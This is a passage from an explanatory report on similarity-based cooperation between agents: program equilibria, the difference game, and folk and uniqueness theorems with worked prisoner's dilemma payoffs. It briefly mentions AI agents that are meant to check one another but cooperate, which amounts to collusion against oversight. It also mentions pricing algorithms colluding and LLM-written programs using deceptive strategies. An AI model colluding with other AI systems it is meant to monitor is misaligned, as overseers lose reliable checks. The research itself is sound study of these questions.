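# Similarity-based cooperation: when agents cooperate because they can tell how alike they are

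## The prisoner's dilemma and agents that can see each other's programs

Similarity-based cooperation is cooperation that is stable because each side cooperates only with agents like itself. The idea applies mainly to software, because two people seldom know how alike their ways of deciding are, whereas two AI agents may run on the same program, or on models from the same company, and may have evidence of it. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) formalized the idea in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*. They proved that a single number describing how alike two agents are can be enough to make cooperation stable, even between agents that meet once and serve only their own side.

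"Cooperation" here means only that both players reach an outcome they prefer to the one they would reach if each looked after itself. Other people may not benefit. For example, Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) point out in *Foundations of Cooperative AI* that we generally want firms to compete on price, so cooperation between their pricing algorithms is a problem.

### The one-shot prisoner's dilemma

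The standard test case is the prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997, revised 2025) traces it to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, who in 1950 had two colleagues play a game of this kind a hundred times in a row. The mathematician Albert Tucker came up with the story about two prisoners, each of whom does better by confessing, no matter what the other does.

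Conitzer and Oesterheld give an example closer to this report's subject. Two charitable funds each have $10,000 to give away. Both value a dollar spent against global warming at 2 units, whichever fund spends it. Each values a dollar spent cleaning its own town's streets at 3 units, and a dollar spent cleaning the other town's streets at zero. If both give to the climate, each gets 40,000 units. If both clean their own streets, each gets 30,000. If only one gives to the climate, it gets 20,000 and the other gets 50,000.

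Subtracting 20,000 from every figure and dividing by 10,000 simplifies the payoffs without changing what either fund prefers. If giving to the climate is "cooperating" and cleaning one's own streets is "defecting", each fund gets 2 when both cooperate and 1 when both defect. When only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Oesterheld and colleagues write the general game with one adjustable number, G, which is the amount a player gains when the other cooperates and must be greater than 1. The table lists the row player's payoff first, with the payoffs for G = 2, the two funds' case, in brackets.

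| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | G, G (2, 2) | 0, G + 1 (0, 3) |
| **Defect** | G + 1, 0 (3, 0) | 1, 1 (1, 1) |

Each player either cooperates, which gives the other player G, or defects, which gives the defector 1. If the other player cooperates, a defector gets G + 1 instead of G, and if the other player defects, a defector gets 1 instead of 0. Defecting is better by exactly 1 whatever the other player does, so game theorists say that it *dominates* cooperating. Yet if both players defect, they get 1 each, when they could have had G each by cooperating.

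The argument applies to a *one-shot* game, in which the players choose at the same time, they never meet again, and the payoffs already include anything they might care about, such as their reputation. When players expect to meet repeatedly, each can punish the other's past defections, and that threat can keep both cooperating. But some games have no second round, and Conitzer and Oesterheld give the example of nuclear war.

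The table defines the recurring terms. A *mixed strategy* assigns a probability to each action. If one player cooperates with probability p and the other with probability q, the first player's expected payoff is Gq + 1 − p. With G = 2 and both probabilities at one half, each player can expect 1.5. The first player's own cooperation only lowers this payoff, while the other player's cooperation raises it with weight G.

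A *best response* is a strategy that earns as much as possible against a given strategy of the other player. Since raising p always lowers a player's own payoff, the best response to every q is p = 0, which means defecting for certain. A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other, so neither player gains by changing strategy alone. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium in this game.

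A player's *minimax payoff* is the lowest payoff the other player can hold them to when they respond as well as possible. In the dilemma, the worst Bob can do to Alice is defect, and her best response is to defect too, so her minimax payoff is 1. An outcome is *individually rational* if it gives every player at least their minimax payoff. It is *Pareto-optimal* if no other outcome is better for one player and at least as good for everyone else. Mutual cooperation is Pareto-optimal, but mutual defection is not. The outcome in which Bob exploits Alice by defecting while she cooperates is also Pareto-optimal, because Bob gets 3, the most he can get, and any change that helps Alice lowers Bob's payoff.

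### A program that cooperates only with itself

The case for defection depends on Bob's action staying the same when Alice changes hers. But his action may change if he can see what kind of agent he is dealing with before he acts. Suppose that Alice and Bob have agents play for them. Each is a *principal*, the person or organisation that chooses the policy its agent will follow. A *policy* is a rule that turns what the agent observes into an action or a probability of each action. Here the policy is a computer program that observes the other program's source code. The dilemma is the *base game*, the game that the programs play for payoffs.

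A program is a set of instructions, but it is also a file that other programs can read and compare. Tennenholtz (2004) used this fact in *Program Equilibrium*, where he considered a program that cooperates if the other player's program is identical to it and defects otherwise. Later writers named this program CliqueBot or IsMeBot. It needs its own text to make the comparison, and *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) gives two ways to provide it. The game can give each program its own source code, or the programmer can write a *quine*, a program that reproduces its own text.

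If G = 2 and both principals submit this program, the texts match, both programs cooperate, and each principal gets 2. In the base game, Alice would switch to defection and get 3. Here she can switch only by submitting a different program, and any different program fails the comparison in Bob's program, which then defects. Alice gets 1 if her new program defects and 0 if it cooperates. The same goes for Bob, so neither gains by changing alone. Tennenholtz calls such a pair a *program equilibrium*, which is a Nash equilibrium of the larger game in which the principals choose programs.

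Alice is an ordinary self-interested player whose choice is visible. She does not need to be generous, or to treat her own choice as evidence about Bob's, as some arguments about copies require. Cooperation is not inevitable, however. If Bob submits a program that always defects, Alice can do no better than defect, so mutual defection is still an equilibrium.

Cooperation that depends on the programs' texts matching is easily spoiled. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, points out that a stray comment in the code is enough. Suppose Bob's program is the same as Alice's except for one comment, which the computer ignores. Each program compares the texts, finds a difference and defects, and both principals get 1, although the two programs follow the same rule. The same thing happens if one program is in C++ and the other in Python. Conitzer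 and Oesterheld add that agents in real use may have to differ. For example, the two funds' programs might each contain code for their own causes. The programs could ignore comments and spacing, but this approach can't be extended to cover every case, because no algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they behave alike.

A program can avoid this problem by working out what the other program will do instead of comparing it with itself. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied a program called FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent cooperates. Critch worked out a version that searches only for proofs up to a set length. Two such FairBots cooperate with each other if the length limit is large enough, although it may look as if they must wait for each other until both searches run out. Critch reports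 that everyone he had seen face the question, dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, got it wrong at first. The FairBots cooperate because of a version of Löb's theorem, a result in logic: if a system can prove that a proof of some statement would make the statement true, then it can prove the statement. A proof that both FairBots cooperate would make them cooperate, so the proof exists, and they find it.

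Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a simpler program that cooperates outright 1% of the time and otherwise simulates the opponent and copies the result. When it plays against itself, each simulation starts another until one hits the 1% case and cooperates, and each simulation before it then copies that result, so the original program cooperates too. With G = 2, a principal who submits a defecting program against it gets an average of 1.02 instead of 2.

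Both of these programs tolerate differences in wording. They still need to read, or run, the whole of the other program.

### Why full transparency is hard to come by

Oesterheld and colleagues name three obstacles to cooperation that rests on reading the other agent's entire program. One is that full transparency is rare. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, nobody thinks people are fully transparent to one another, though they predict each other well enough to seem at least "translucent". Firms and countries may be more transparent, the entry says, because they may have to deliberate in public. Software could in principle be fully transparent. But a company that sells access to a model usually has commercial reasons to keep its inner workings private, and even a company that publishes its code must convince the other side that it really runs that code.

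Another obstacle is that full transparency makes too many outcomes stable. Tennenholtz proved that every individually rational outcome of a game results from some program equilibrium. His construction extends the equal-code program. Each program contains a strategy for every player, carries out its own part if the other program's text is as expected, and otherwise holds the other player down to the minimax payoff. With G = 2, one such equilibrium has Alice always cooperating and Bob cooperating 60% of the time. Alice gets 1.2 and Bob gets 2.4, and any other program would get Alice at most 1. If she submits the program for an even split while Bob submits the program for the split that favours him, the texts differ and both defect.

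In the prisoner's dilemma, no equilibrium can be worse for anyone than mutual defection, because mutual defection already gives each player the minimax payoff. In other games, transparency can add equilibria that are worse for everyone. Suppose each player also has a third action, which gives them nothing and takes 3 from the other player. Without transparency nobody would use it, since defecting always gives a higher payoff, and both would get 1. With transparency there is a program equilibrium in which Alice defects and Bob harms her, which leaves Alice with −2 and Bob with 0. Bob keeps harming her because Alice's program would harm him if he submitted any other program. In an interview with the podcaster Daniel Filan, Oesterheld likewise said that full transparency can make matters worse because there is so much more to choose from.

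The remaining obstacle concerns neural networks, which consist of large arrays of numbers called weights or parameters. If two networks each take all of the other's parameters as input, at least one must handle an input with at least as many numbers as it has parameters. Machine learning, by contrast, has mostly succeeded with models that are orders of magnitude larger than their inputs. A network with ten billion weights, facing another of the same size, would have to read ten billion numbers before its first move. If each number needed its own weight, the network would have none left for anything else. In 2023 Oesterheld and colleagues knew of no successful attempt to train general-purpose networks in this setting.

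Short programs avoid the problem of size. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had large language models write programs for games of this kind. The models reached approximate program equilibria, and their programs included both cooperative and deceptive strategies. This brings the setting closer to practice. However, the players see only the short programs, not the networks that wrote them, so the result does not help two agents that act directly from their own weights.

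Such agents will usually still know something about each other. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) mentions agents that can ask a model questions without seeing its weights, and agents that know little more than that they share a base model family or a company. A *base model* is a network that has completed the first and largest stage of training, in which it learns general patterns from a vast amount of text and other data. *Fine-tuning* is further training that adapts the base model to particular uses. A *prompt* is the text a model receives as input. Two agents can therefore share a base model but differ in their fine-tuning or prompts, and the difference may or may not affect whether they cooperate.

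Duclaux and colleagues also proved a limit on what partial knowledge can do. If each player can always replace its program with one that acts differently but looks the same to the opponent, the outcomes of the equilibria in which nobody randomises are exactly those of the base game, which in the dilemma means mutual defection. For example, knowing that Bob's agent comes from the same company as Alice's doesn't help her if he can make it defect without her noticing. When players could not always make such undetected changes, greater transparency increased cooperation in experiments on the dilemma. It raised both the amount that equilibria could sustain and the amount that emerged when the more successful programs spread through a simulated population.

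The equal-code program reads all of the other program but uses only one fact about it, whether the two texts are the same. This is a crude *similarity signal*, meaning information about how alike two agents' policies are that does not reveal the policies themselves. Oesterheld and colleagues replaced it with a graded, possibly noisy score in what this report calls the difference game. This raises the question of how much cooperation survives when agents see only how alike they are.

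## Cooperating on a single number: the difference game

Suppose Alice's and Bob's agents can't read each other's code. Before acting, each agent sees a single number, which is low if the two agents' policies are alike and high if they differ. Oesterheld and colleagues formalized this situation in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* as a "diff meta game", or *difference game*. In some versions, Alice and Bob can cooperate every time, and neither would gain by changing policy.

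### The rules

A difference game starts from a base game, such as the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, and has four steps.

1. Each principal submits a policy. Here a policy is a rule that assigns a strategy in the base game to every possible *difference score*. The strategy can be mixed, for example "cooperate with probability 0.7".
2. A *difference function* takes the two policies as input and produces two scores, one for each agent. It can be partly random, so the same pair of policies may get different scores on different occasions.
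3. Each agent reads its own score and plays the strategy that its policy assigns to that score.
4. The principals receive the payoffs of the base game.

If the policies are π₁ and π₂ and the scores are d₁ and d₂, the first principal's payoff is the expected value of u₁(π₁(d₁), π₂(d₂)), where u₁ is the first player's payoff in the base game. An equilibrium of the difference game is a Nash equilibrium between the principals' policies.

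The difference function computes the scores by comparing the agents' complete policies, including the actions they specify for scores that never come up. Its output does not depend on what the agents end up doing, so the setup is not circular even though the agents' behaviour depends on the scores.

The principals make all the strategic choices. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, describe the difference game as operating "one level higher" than their own model, in which an agent is already in the dilemma and knows how similar the other agent is. That agent has to decide whether its own cooperation is evidence that the other will cooperate, and philosophers disagree about that. A principal can skip the question, as Alice could when she chose a program, and just find the policy that earns the most. In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld called this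 outside view a trick that works surprisingly well on a very hard philosophical problem.

### What the score has to measure

The definition allows any difference function. A number with enough digits could encode the other agent's entire policy, which would restore full transparency. If the score is instead the same for every pair of policies, the equilibria are those of the base game, and both agents defect in the dilemma. Oesterheld and colleagues are interested in scores that measure difference in the ordinary sense.

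The score can support cooperation only if it reflects how the agents play the game at hand. Oesterheld gave Filan the example of a signal about hair colour, which is useless. A very broad signal may also be useless, because two agents that share 99% of their code may differ in the 1% that decides whether to cooperate.

The score must also depend on the policy itself. Suppose instead that each principal submits a policy and a separate label from 1 to 100, and that each agent sees only the other's label. Alice's agent could cooperate with agents that share its label. But Bob can copy her label and submit a policy that defects, and Alice's agent will see no difference. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that both policies always defect in every equilibrium of this game. Such labels can still sustain some cooperation in simulated populations, though not in equilibrium. A cooperative group forms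 around one label, defectors with the same label take it over, and another cooperative group forms around another label, in a cycle that keeps repeating.

The difference function, by contrast, takes the policies as input, so the score can reflect a switch to a policy that defects. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that a trusted mediator might supply the score, or that the agents might be able to see that the same code base generated both policies. As Kundu and colleagues note, the construction of the score is taken as given, and computing a credible one for real agents is a separate problem.

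### Policies with a cut-off

Most of the theory concerns *threshold policies*, simple policies that consist of a cut-off and two strategies. The agent plays one strategy if the score is at or below the cut-off and the other if the score is above it.

In the dilemma, the useful threshold policies cooperate when the score is at or below the cut-off and defect when it is above. Cooperating at every score gives the other principal no reason to submit a similar policy, and cooperating only at high scores rewards submitting a different one. If both principals use only useful policies, each policy is described by a single number, its cut-off, so the distance between the two cut-offs is a natural measure of how much the policies differ.

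Suppose first that the agents observe this distance exactly, that G = 2, and that both principals submit a cut-off of 1. The distance is 0, so both agents cooperate and each principal gets 2. But Alice can lower her cut-off to 0.4. The distance becomes 0.6, which is above her cut-off and below Bob's, so her agent defects while his cooperates. She gets 3 and he gets 0. Alice can gain in this way whenever the two share a positive cut-off. She can't if both submit exactly 0, because any change she makes then pushes the distance above Bob's cut-off and his agent defects too. So without noise, the condition for cooperation is as strict as it was with the program that compares source code, where a single stray comment ended cooperation.

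Surprisingly, adding noise makes more lenient policies stable. With noise, every small difference can make Bob's agent slightly less likely to cooperate, so Alice can no longer exploit Bob's tolerance without consequence.

### The central example

Suppose each agent observes the distance between the cut-offs plus its own random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The two random numbers are independent.

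Suppose Alice submits a cut-off of 1/2 and Bob submits 3/4, so the distance is 1/4. Alice's agent cooperates if 1/4 plus its noise is at most 1/2. This requires noise of at most 1/4, which has probability 1/4. Bob's agent cooperates if 1/4 plus its noise is at most 3/4, which has probability 1/2. With G = 3, Alice's expected payoff is 3 × 1/2 + 1 − 1/4 = 2.25, and Bob's is 3 × 1/4 + 1 − 1/2 = 1.25.

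This is not an equilibrium. If Bob lowered his cut-off to 1/2, the distance would be zero, both agents would cooperate half the time, and he would get 2. Alice could also gain by raising hers to 3/4. Both would then cooperate three quarters of the time, and she would get 2.5.

Now suppose both submit 1. The distance is 0 and the noise never exceeds 1, so both agents always cooperate and each principal gets 3. Would Alice gain by lowering her cut-off by a small amount d, to 1 − d?

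The distance is now d. Bob's agent cooperates if d plus its noise is at most 1, which has probability 1 − d. Alice's agent cooperates if d plus its noise is at most 1 − d, which has probability 1 − 2d. Her agent's probability of cooperating falls twice as fast as Bob's because she has raised the score for both agents and lowered the cut-off only for her own.

So Alice defects with probability 2d, which earns her 2d, and she receives G from Bob's cooperation with probability 1 − d. Her payoff is 2d + G(1 − d). With G = 3 this is 3 − d, less than the 3 she had before. The formula holds until d reaches 1/2, when her agent always defects. Lowering the cut-off further only reduces Bob's cooperation.

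With G = 1.5, the same formula gives Alice a payoff of 1.5 + 0.5d, so she gains by lowering her cut-off. She does best at a cut-off of 1/2, where she gets 1.75 instead of 1.5. The table gives her payoff for several cut-offs while Bob's cut-off stays at 1.

| Alice's cut-off | Alice's agent cooperates | Bob's agent cooperates | Payoff if G = 3 | Payoff if G = 2 | Payoff if G = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
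| 1.2 | 100% | 80% | 2.4 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 0.8 | 60% | 80% | 2.8 | 2 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 0% | 50% | 2.5 | 2 | 1.75 |
| 0.2 | 0% | 20% | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The top row shows why Alice has no reason to set her cut-off above Bob's. Doing so would raise the difference her agent sees by as much as it raises her cut-off, so her agent would cooperate as often as before. Bob's agent would also see a larger difference, but his cut-off would be unchanged, so it would cooperate less often. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that this holds for every distribution of the noise.

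So she could gain only by lowering her cut-off, which would save her 2d because she cooperates less but lose her G × d because Bob cooperates less. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium if G is at least 2. The two charitable funds in the earlier example just meet this condition. If they valued a dollar spent on the climate at 2.25 units instead of 2, G would be 3. If they valued it at 1.8, G would be 1.5 and mutual cooperation would no longer be an equilibrium.

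At G = 2 the equilibrium is fragile. Alice gets the same payoff from any cut-off between 1/2 and 1, but her choice greatly affects Bob's payoff. If she submits 1/2 while he submits 1, her agent always defects and his cooperates half the time, so he gets 0.5, half of what he would get from mutual defection. When G is above 2, any change by Alice lowers her own payoff, so game theorists call the equilibrium *strict*.

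### Which cut-offs are stable

A cut-off of 1 is special only because it gives the most cooperation. If both submit 0.6, for instance, both agents cooperate 60% of the time. Alice faces the same trade-off as before if she lowers her cut-off, and she has no reason to raise it.

Oesterheld and colleagues proved that when G is at least 2 and the noise is spread evenly between 0 and any positive number ε, there are two kinds of equilibrium. In one, both cut-offs are 0 or lower and both agents always defect. In the other, both principals submit the same cut-off, which is above 0 and no higher than ε. Each agent then cooperates with probability equal to the cut-off divided by ε, which can be anything from just above 0 to 1.

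Shared cut-offs above ε also lead to full cooperation, but they are not stable. Suppose the noise runs from 0 to 1 and both submit 2. Bob's agent cooperates for certain at any distance up to 1, so Alice can lower her cut-off to 1 without losing his cooperation. Her own agent then defects for certain, so she gets G + 1 and he gets 0. To deter this, Bob needs a cut-off low enough that any difference between them makes his agent more likely to defect.

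The principals still have to settle on the same cut-off. Both prefer ε to anything lower, so it is the obvious choice, but the definition of an equilibrium does not require them to choose it. The theorems about which outcomes a score can support address whether more general assumptions single out one best equilibrium.

The requirement that G be at least 2 is specific to this score. Without noise, cooperating only with an exact match works for every G above 1. Oesterheld and colleagues also analysed policies without a sharp cut-off, whose probability of cooperating falls in a straight line from 1 at a score of 0 to 0 at some score a. They measured the difference between two policies as the average gap between their probabilities of cooperating over scores from 0 to some limit K, and added uniform noise between 0 and ε. Two copies of the straight-line policy form an equilibrium if G is at least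 1 + aK/ε.

If a and K are both 0.2 and ε is 0.1, the formula gives 1.4, so G = 1.5 is enough here, although it was too low for cut-offs. But noise alone now raises the scores enough that two identical agents cooperate only 75% of the time. A steeper line would make Bob's agent respond more sharply to differences, but it would also make identical agents cooperate less.

### More noise does not always mean less cooperation

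In the central example, cooperation remains possible however large the noise is. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that if the noise is multiplied by any positive number, multiplying both cut-offs by the same number leaves every payoff unchanged. Oesterheld told Filan that noise spread evenly between 0 and 100,000 still allows full cooperation if both principals submit a cut-off of 100,000. Lowering one's cut-off by 1 then has very little effect on either agent, but the gain and the loss shrink in the same proportion, so with G = 3 the loss is still larger.

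This result holds only if the principals can spread their cut-offs over as wide a range as the noise. If cut-offs could not exceed 1 while the noise ran up to 100,000, two identical agents would cooperate at most once in 100,000 games. The result also assumes that both principals know how large the noise is and can adjust to it. It therefore doesn't show that a poor measurement of similarity is as good as an accurate one.

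Even when the size of the noise does not matter, its shape does, because noise with no upper limit rules out an equilibrium with full cooperation. No finite cut-off guarantees cooperation, since the score always has some chance of exceeding it. Both agents can cooperate with certainty only if they cooperate whatever the score, and then either principal would gain by switching to a policy that always defects.

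How much cooperation remains depends on G and on where the noise is concentrated. Suppose G = 2 and the noise has a distribution with a single peak and some probability in every interval, such as the normal distribution (the bell curve). Oesterheld and colleagues proved that two cut-offs then form an equilibrium exactly when they are equal and no higher than the peak. Half of a normal distribution lies below its peak, so with normal noise neither agent can cooperate more than half the time in equilibrium.

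To see why, suppose that both submit a cut-off t and Alice lowers hers by d. Bob's agent stops cooperating when its noise lies between t − d and t. Alice's stops when its noise lies between t − 2d and t, a range twice as long. With G = 2, Alice loses twice as much when Bob's agent stops cooperating as she gains when her own does. She therefore benefits if noise is more likely to fall in the lower half of her agent's range, from t − 2d to t − d, than in the upper half. If t is below the peak, values closer to t are more likely, so the upper half is more likely and Alice loses. If t is above the peak, she benefits from a small enough reduction.

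For example, suppose the noise is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If both principals submit a cut-off of 1, each agent cooperates about 84% of the time and each principal gets 1.84. If Alice then lowers her cut-off to 0.5, her agent cooperates 50% of the time and Bob's 69%, and her payoff rises to 1.88. If both principals instead submit 0, each agent cooperates half the time and each principal gets 1.5. If Alice then lowers her cut-off by 0.5, her payoff falls to 1.46.

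Making the noise smaller doesn't help, since this is only another change of scale. Filan found it hard to accept that even a tiny amount of normal noise would destroy half of the cooperation. Oesterheld replied that the result holds for particular payoffs. The limit is much weaker when cooperation is worth more. With G = 3 and the same normal noise, two cut-offs of 1.5 form an equilibrium in which both agents cooperate 93% of the time. Skewing the noise also changes the limit. If 90% of the noise lies below the peak, the agents can cooperate 90% of the time even with G = 2.

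An older model from economics uses a cruder signal, whose accuracy matters directly. In *The Evolution of Cooperation Through Imitation*, Levine and Pesendorfer (2001) studied players whose strategy determines how they respond to signals and also affects what their opponents can notice about them. Their example is a person who rarely lies and blushes when he does. In *Codes of Conduct, Private Information, and Repeated Games*, Block and Levine (2012) worked out a prisoner's dilemma with G = 5 in which each player gets one of two signals, "same strategy" or "different strategy". The cooperative strategy is to cooperate on "same" and defect on "different".

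The signals can miss a real difference, or they can give a false alarm by showing a difference between identical strategies. With G = 5 and no false alarms, cooperation is stable as long as the signal catches at least 20% of real differences. If identical strategies set off a false alarm 10% of the time, the signal must catch at least 28%. With G = 2, these thresholds rise to 50% and 55%. Block and Levine found that when the players meet for two rounds instead of one, catching 10% is enough for G = 5 without false alarms, because a player who plans to defect in the last round may already face defection in the first.

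Unlike the principals in the difference game, these players have no cut-off to adjust when the signal gets worse. A slight departure from the cooperative strategy is also as likely to be caught as a complete one, so a player who departs at all may as well defect every time. The kind of errors in a similarity score therefore matters for real agents. If the score is sometimes zero whatever the policies are, perhaps because one side has manipulated it, the incentive to cooperate weakens, and changing the cut-off cannot fix this.

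### Mutual defection is always an equilibrium

Mutual defection is still an equilibrium here, as it was when programs could read each other's code. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that every equilibrium of the base game carries over to the difference game, for any difference function, as long as the principals can submit policies that ignore the score.

A cooperative cut-off doesn't lower Alice's payoff against an opponent who always defects. In the central example, if Bob's cut-off is 0 or lower and hers is 1, the score is always above her cut-off, so her agent defects too and she gets 1, as she would have by always defecting. She can do worse against an opponent who is somewhat similar. If Bob submits 1/2, for example, she gets only 0.5 when G = 2.

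But Alice also gains nothing by moving to a cooperative cut-off until Bob's policy rewards similarity. Each can wait for the other indefinitely, and learning agents that start from random policies can get stuck the same way.

Levine and Pesendorfer asked which equilibrium a population would reach if its members mostly copied the most successful strategy in use, sometimes copied one another at random, and very rarely tried something new. If players could tell for certain whether an opponent used the same strategy, the population cooperated fully in the long run. If their information was poor enough, the population settled at the equilibrium of the base game, which in the dilemma is mutual defection.

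## Which outcomes a similarity signal can support

The uniform-noise example shows that one score can make cooperation stable in one game. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, Oesterheld and colleagues also show that someone free to choose any difference function for a two-player game can make an outcome stable if and only if it gives each player at least their minimax payoff.

### The folk theorem

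Game theorists call a result of this kind a *folk theorem*, after one about repeated games that they knew for years before anyone published it. In any two-player game, the agents can play a given pair of strategies, mixed or pure, in equilibrium under some difference function if and only if the pair is individually rational. The theorem assumes that the principals can submit every threshold policy, and it still holds if they can submit other policies too.

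The result also holds if the similarity score has no noise, is the same for both agents and can only be 0 or 1. A single bit can therefore support the same outcomes as Tennenholtz's fully transparent programs.

One half of the proof is that no equilibrium can give a principal less than the minimax payoff, because the principal can choose a policy that ignores the score. In the dilemma, a policy that always defects earns at least 1 whatever the other side does, so no equilibrium can give Alice less than 1.

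The other half is a construction, which works for any individually rational outcome.

1. Write down the strategy that each player is to use in the chosen outcome.
2. Give each principal a threshold policy with a cut-off of 1/2. At or below the cut-off, the agent plays its part of the outcome. Above it, the agent plays the strategy that holds the other player down to the minimax payoff.
3. Let the score be 0 for both agents if the principals submit exactly these two policies, and 1 for both if either principal submits anything else.

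If both principals submit the expected policies, the agents see 0 and play the chosen outcome. If Alice submits something else, Bob's agent sees 1 and holds her to her minimax payoff, which is no more than she would have got by submitting the expected policy. The same goes for Bob. This is Tennenholtz's construction, except that the comparison is now part of the score instead of the programs.

The two strategies in this construction need not be alike. Oesterheld and colleagues give an example with G = 2 in which Alice always cooperates and Bob cooperates two thirds of the time. Alice's payoff is 2 × 2/3 = 4/3. Bob's is 2 + 1/3 = 7/3, because he receives 2 from her cooperation and earns 1 in the third of cases in which he defects. Each policy defects when the score is 1, so a player who departs from their policy gets at most 1, and neither gains by departing.

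The right score could also support an outcome that is even better for Bob. Alice gets at least 1 as long as he cooperates at least half the time, so she could get 1 while he gets 2.5. As with full transparency, games with more harmful actions also gain equilibria that are worse for both players.

### A score made to fit the outcome

"Similarity-based cooperation" is an odd name for this, because the score depends on whether the principals submitted the two expected policies, not on whether the policies submitted are alike. In the lopsided example, the score is 0 when Alice's policy meets Bob's, even though only one of them always cooperates at that score. The score is 1 when Alice's policy meets an exact copy of itself.

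For each of these outcomes, a score can be built that supports it, but the theorem does not show that any single score supports them all. Oesterheld and colleagues expect a given measure of similarity to support far fewer. For instance, all the cooperative equilibria of the uniform-noise example are symmetric. In an interview on Filan's podcast, AXRP (2023), Oesterheld called the way the strange equilibria arise "very non-natural", since it needs an asymmetric difference function even when the game is symmetric.

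The agents read only a single bit, but whoever computes it has to know both policies well enough to recognise them. Under the theorem, the scorer can in effect choose the outcome. Duclaux and colleagues build their model around such a choice, made by a designer who decides what each program can observe about the other. This designer may want less cooperation, because their main application is AI agents that are supposed to check one another, where cooperating means colluding.

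The folk theorem is best read as a limit on the outcomes that any score could support. To find out which outcomes a score that really measures similarity would support, we have to specify the properties of such a score.

### The uniqueness theorem

Oesterheld and colleagues did this in a second theorem, which has five conditions. Two concern the game and three concern the score.

- **The game is symmetric.** Both players have the same actions, and if they swap actions they also swap payoffs.
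- **The payoffs are additively decomposable.** Each player's payoff is the sum of one amount that depends only on their own action and another that depends only on the other player's action.
- **The score is symmetric.** It makes no difference which principal submits which policy, and both agents' scores behave in the same way.
- **Copies score as most similar.** For any policy and any number, the score is at least as likely to fall below that number when the policy meets a copy of itself as when it meets anything else.
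- **High scores are uninformative.** Whatever strategy a principal wants its agent to play, it can find a policy that plays something as close to it as desired while looking as different from the other side's policy as any policy can.

The theorem is that, under these conditions, any equilibrium not *Pareto-dominated* by another gives both principals the same payoff. One equilibrium Pareto-dominates another if it is better for one principal and at least as good for the other. In the dilemma, equal payoffs mean that both agents cooperate equally often.

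In an additively decomposable game, player i's payoff has the form uᵢ(a₁, a₂) = uᵢ,₁(a₁) + uᵢ,₂(a₂), where a₁ and a₂ are the two players' actions. This means that the effect of Alice's action on Bob's payoff does not depend on what Bob does. In a later interview, AXRP's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), Oesterheld gives the example of a game where each player either raises their own payoff by one or raises the other player's by three, which is the dilemma with G = 3.

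Not every prisoner's dilemma has this property. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting gains a player 2 against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector. Because the gain from defecting is not fixed, the theorem does not apply.

When payoffs do add up in this way, only the frequency of each player's actions matters, not whether particular actions coincide. This also helps in the setting that Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) studied in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, where programs simulate each other without a shared source of random numbers. In general, such programs cannot reach every outcome that Tennenholtz's theorem allows, but a folk theorem holds for them when payoffs are additive.

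The condition on high scores is the least intuitive, and a game from the appendix of Oesterheld and colleagues' paper shows what it rules out. Each player can do nothing, take (gaining 1 while the other player loses 2) or wreck (losing 1 while the other player loses 5). Without a signal, both would take, and each would end up with −1. The signal is a score that is 0 if the two policies have any action in common and 1 if they have none. Alice submits a policy that wrecks when the score is 0 and takes when it is 1.

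Bob's best reply is to do nothing at every score. The policies then share no action, so Alice takes and gets 1, while Bob gets −2. If Bob's policy also took, it would resemble Alice's, she would wreck, and he would get −4. The score rates copies as most similar and treats both players alike, yet Alice uses it to punish Bob for resembling her. This works because she can infer from a high score that Bob is not taking. Her threat would fail if he could take and still look different from her.

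### Why the worse-off principal copies

In the dilemma, the core of the proof is that an agent in equilibrium must cooperate at least as much at low scores as at high ones. Otherwise the other principal would do better with a policy that always defects and looks as different as possible.

Suppose that Bob earns more than Alice. In the dilemma, this means he cooperates with a lower probability, q, than her probability, p. Her payoff is Gq + 1 − p. If she submits a copy of his policy instead, low scores become at least as likely as before, because copies score as most similar. Both agents then cooperate with some probability r that is at least q, and she gets Gr + 1 − r, or 1 + (G − 1)r. That is at least Gq + 1 − q, which is more than her original payoff because q is smaller than p. She therefore gains by copying, so the unequal pair was not an equilibrium.

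The lopsided example fails this test if copies must count as most similar. Alice got 4/3 in that example, but if she copies Bob's policy, both agents cooperate two thirds of the time and she gets 2 × 2/3 + 1/3 = 5/3. The folk theorem's score prevented this only because it classified two identical policies as different.

The proof for other additive games needs more cases, because an action can help the other player without lowering one's own payoff. Suppose one kind of cooperation gives the other player 3, another gives 2, and neither lowers the giver's payoff. If Alice gives 3 and Bob gives 2, Bob is better off than Alice, but she gains nothing by copying him. In the proof, Bob copies Alice instead. If both submit her more generous policy, Bob loses nothing and Alice gains. This pair is also an equilibrium, and it dominates the unequal one if that exists.

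### A game of chicken inside the dilemma

Copying the better-off player helps the worse-off player only if the copied behaviour is worth as much when both adopt it. Oesterheld and colleagues give a counterexample, a dilemma in which two players who cooperate must also play chicken. In chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each wants the other to swerve. The table lists the row player's payoff first.

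| | Defect | Dare | Swerve |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Defect** | 0, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Dare** | −5, 5 | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |
| **Swerve** | −5, 5 | 1, 3 | 1, 1 |

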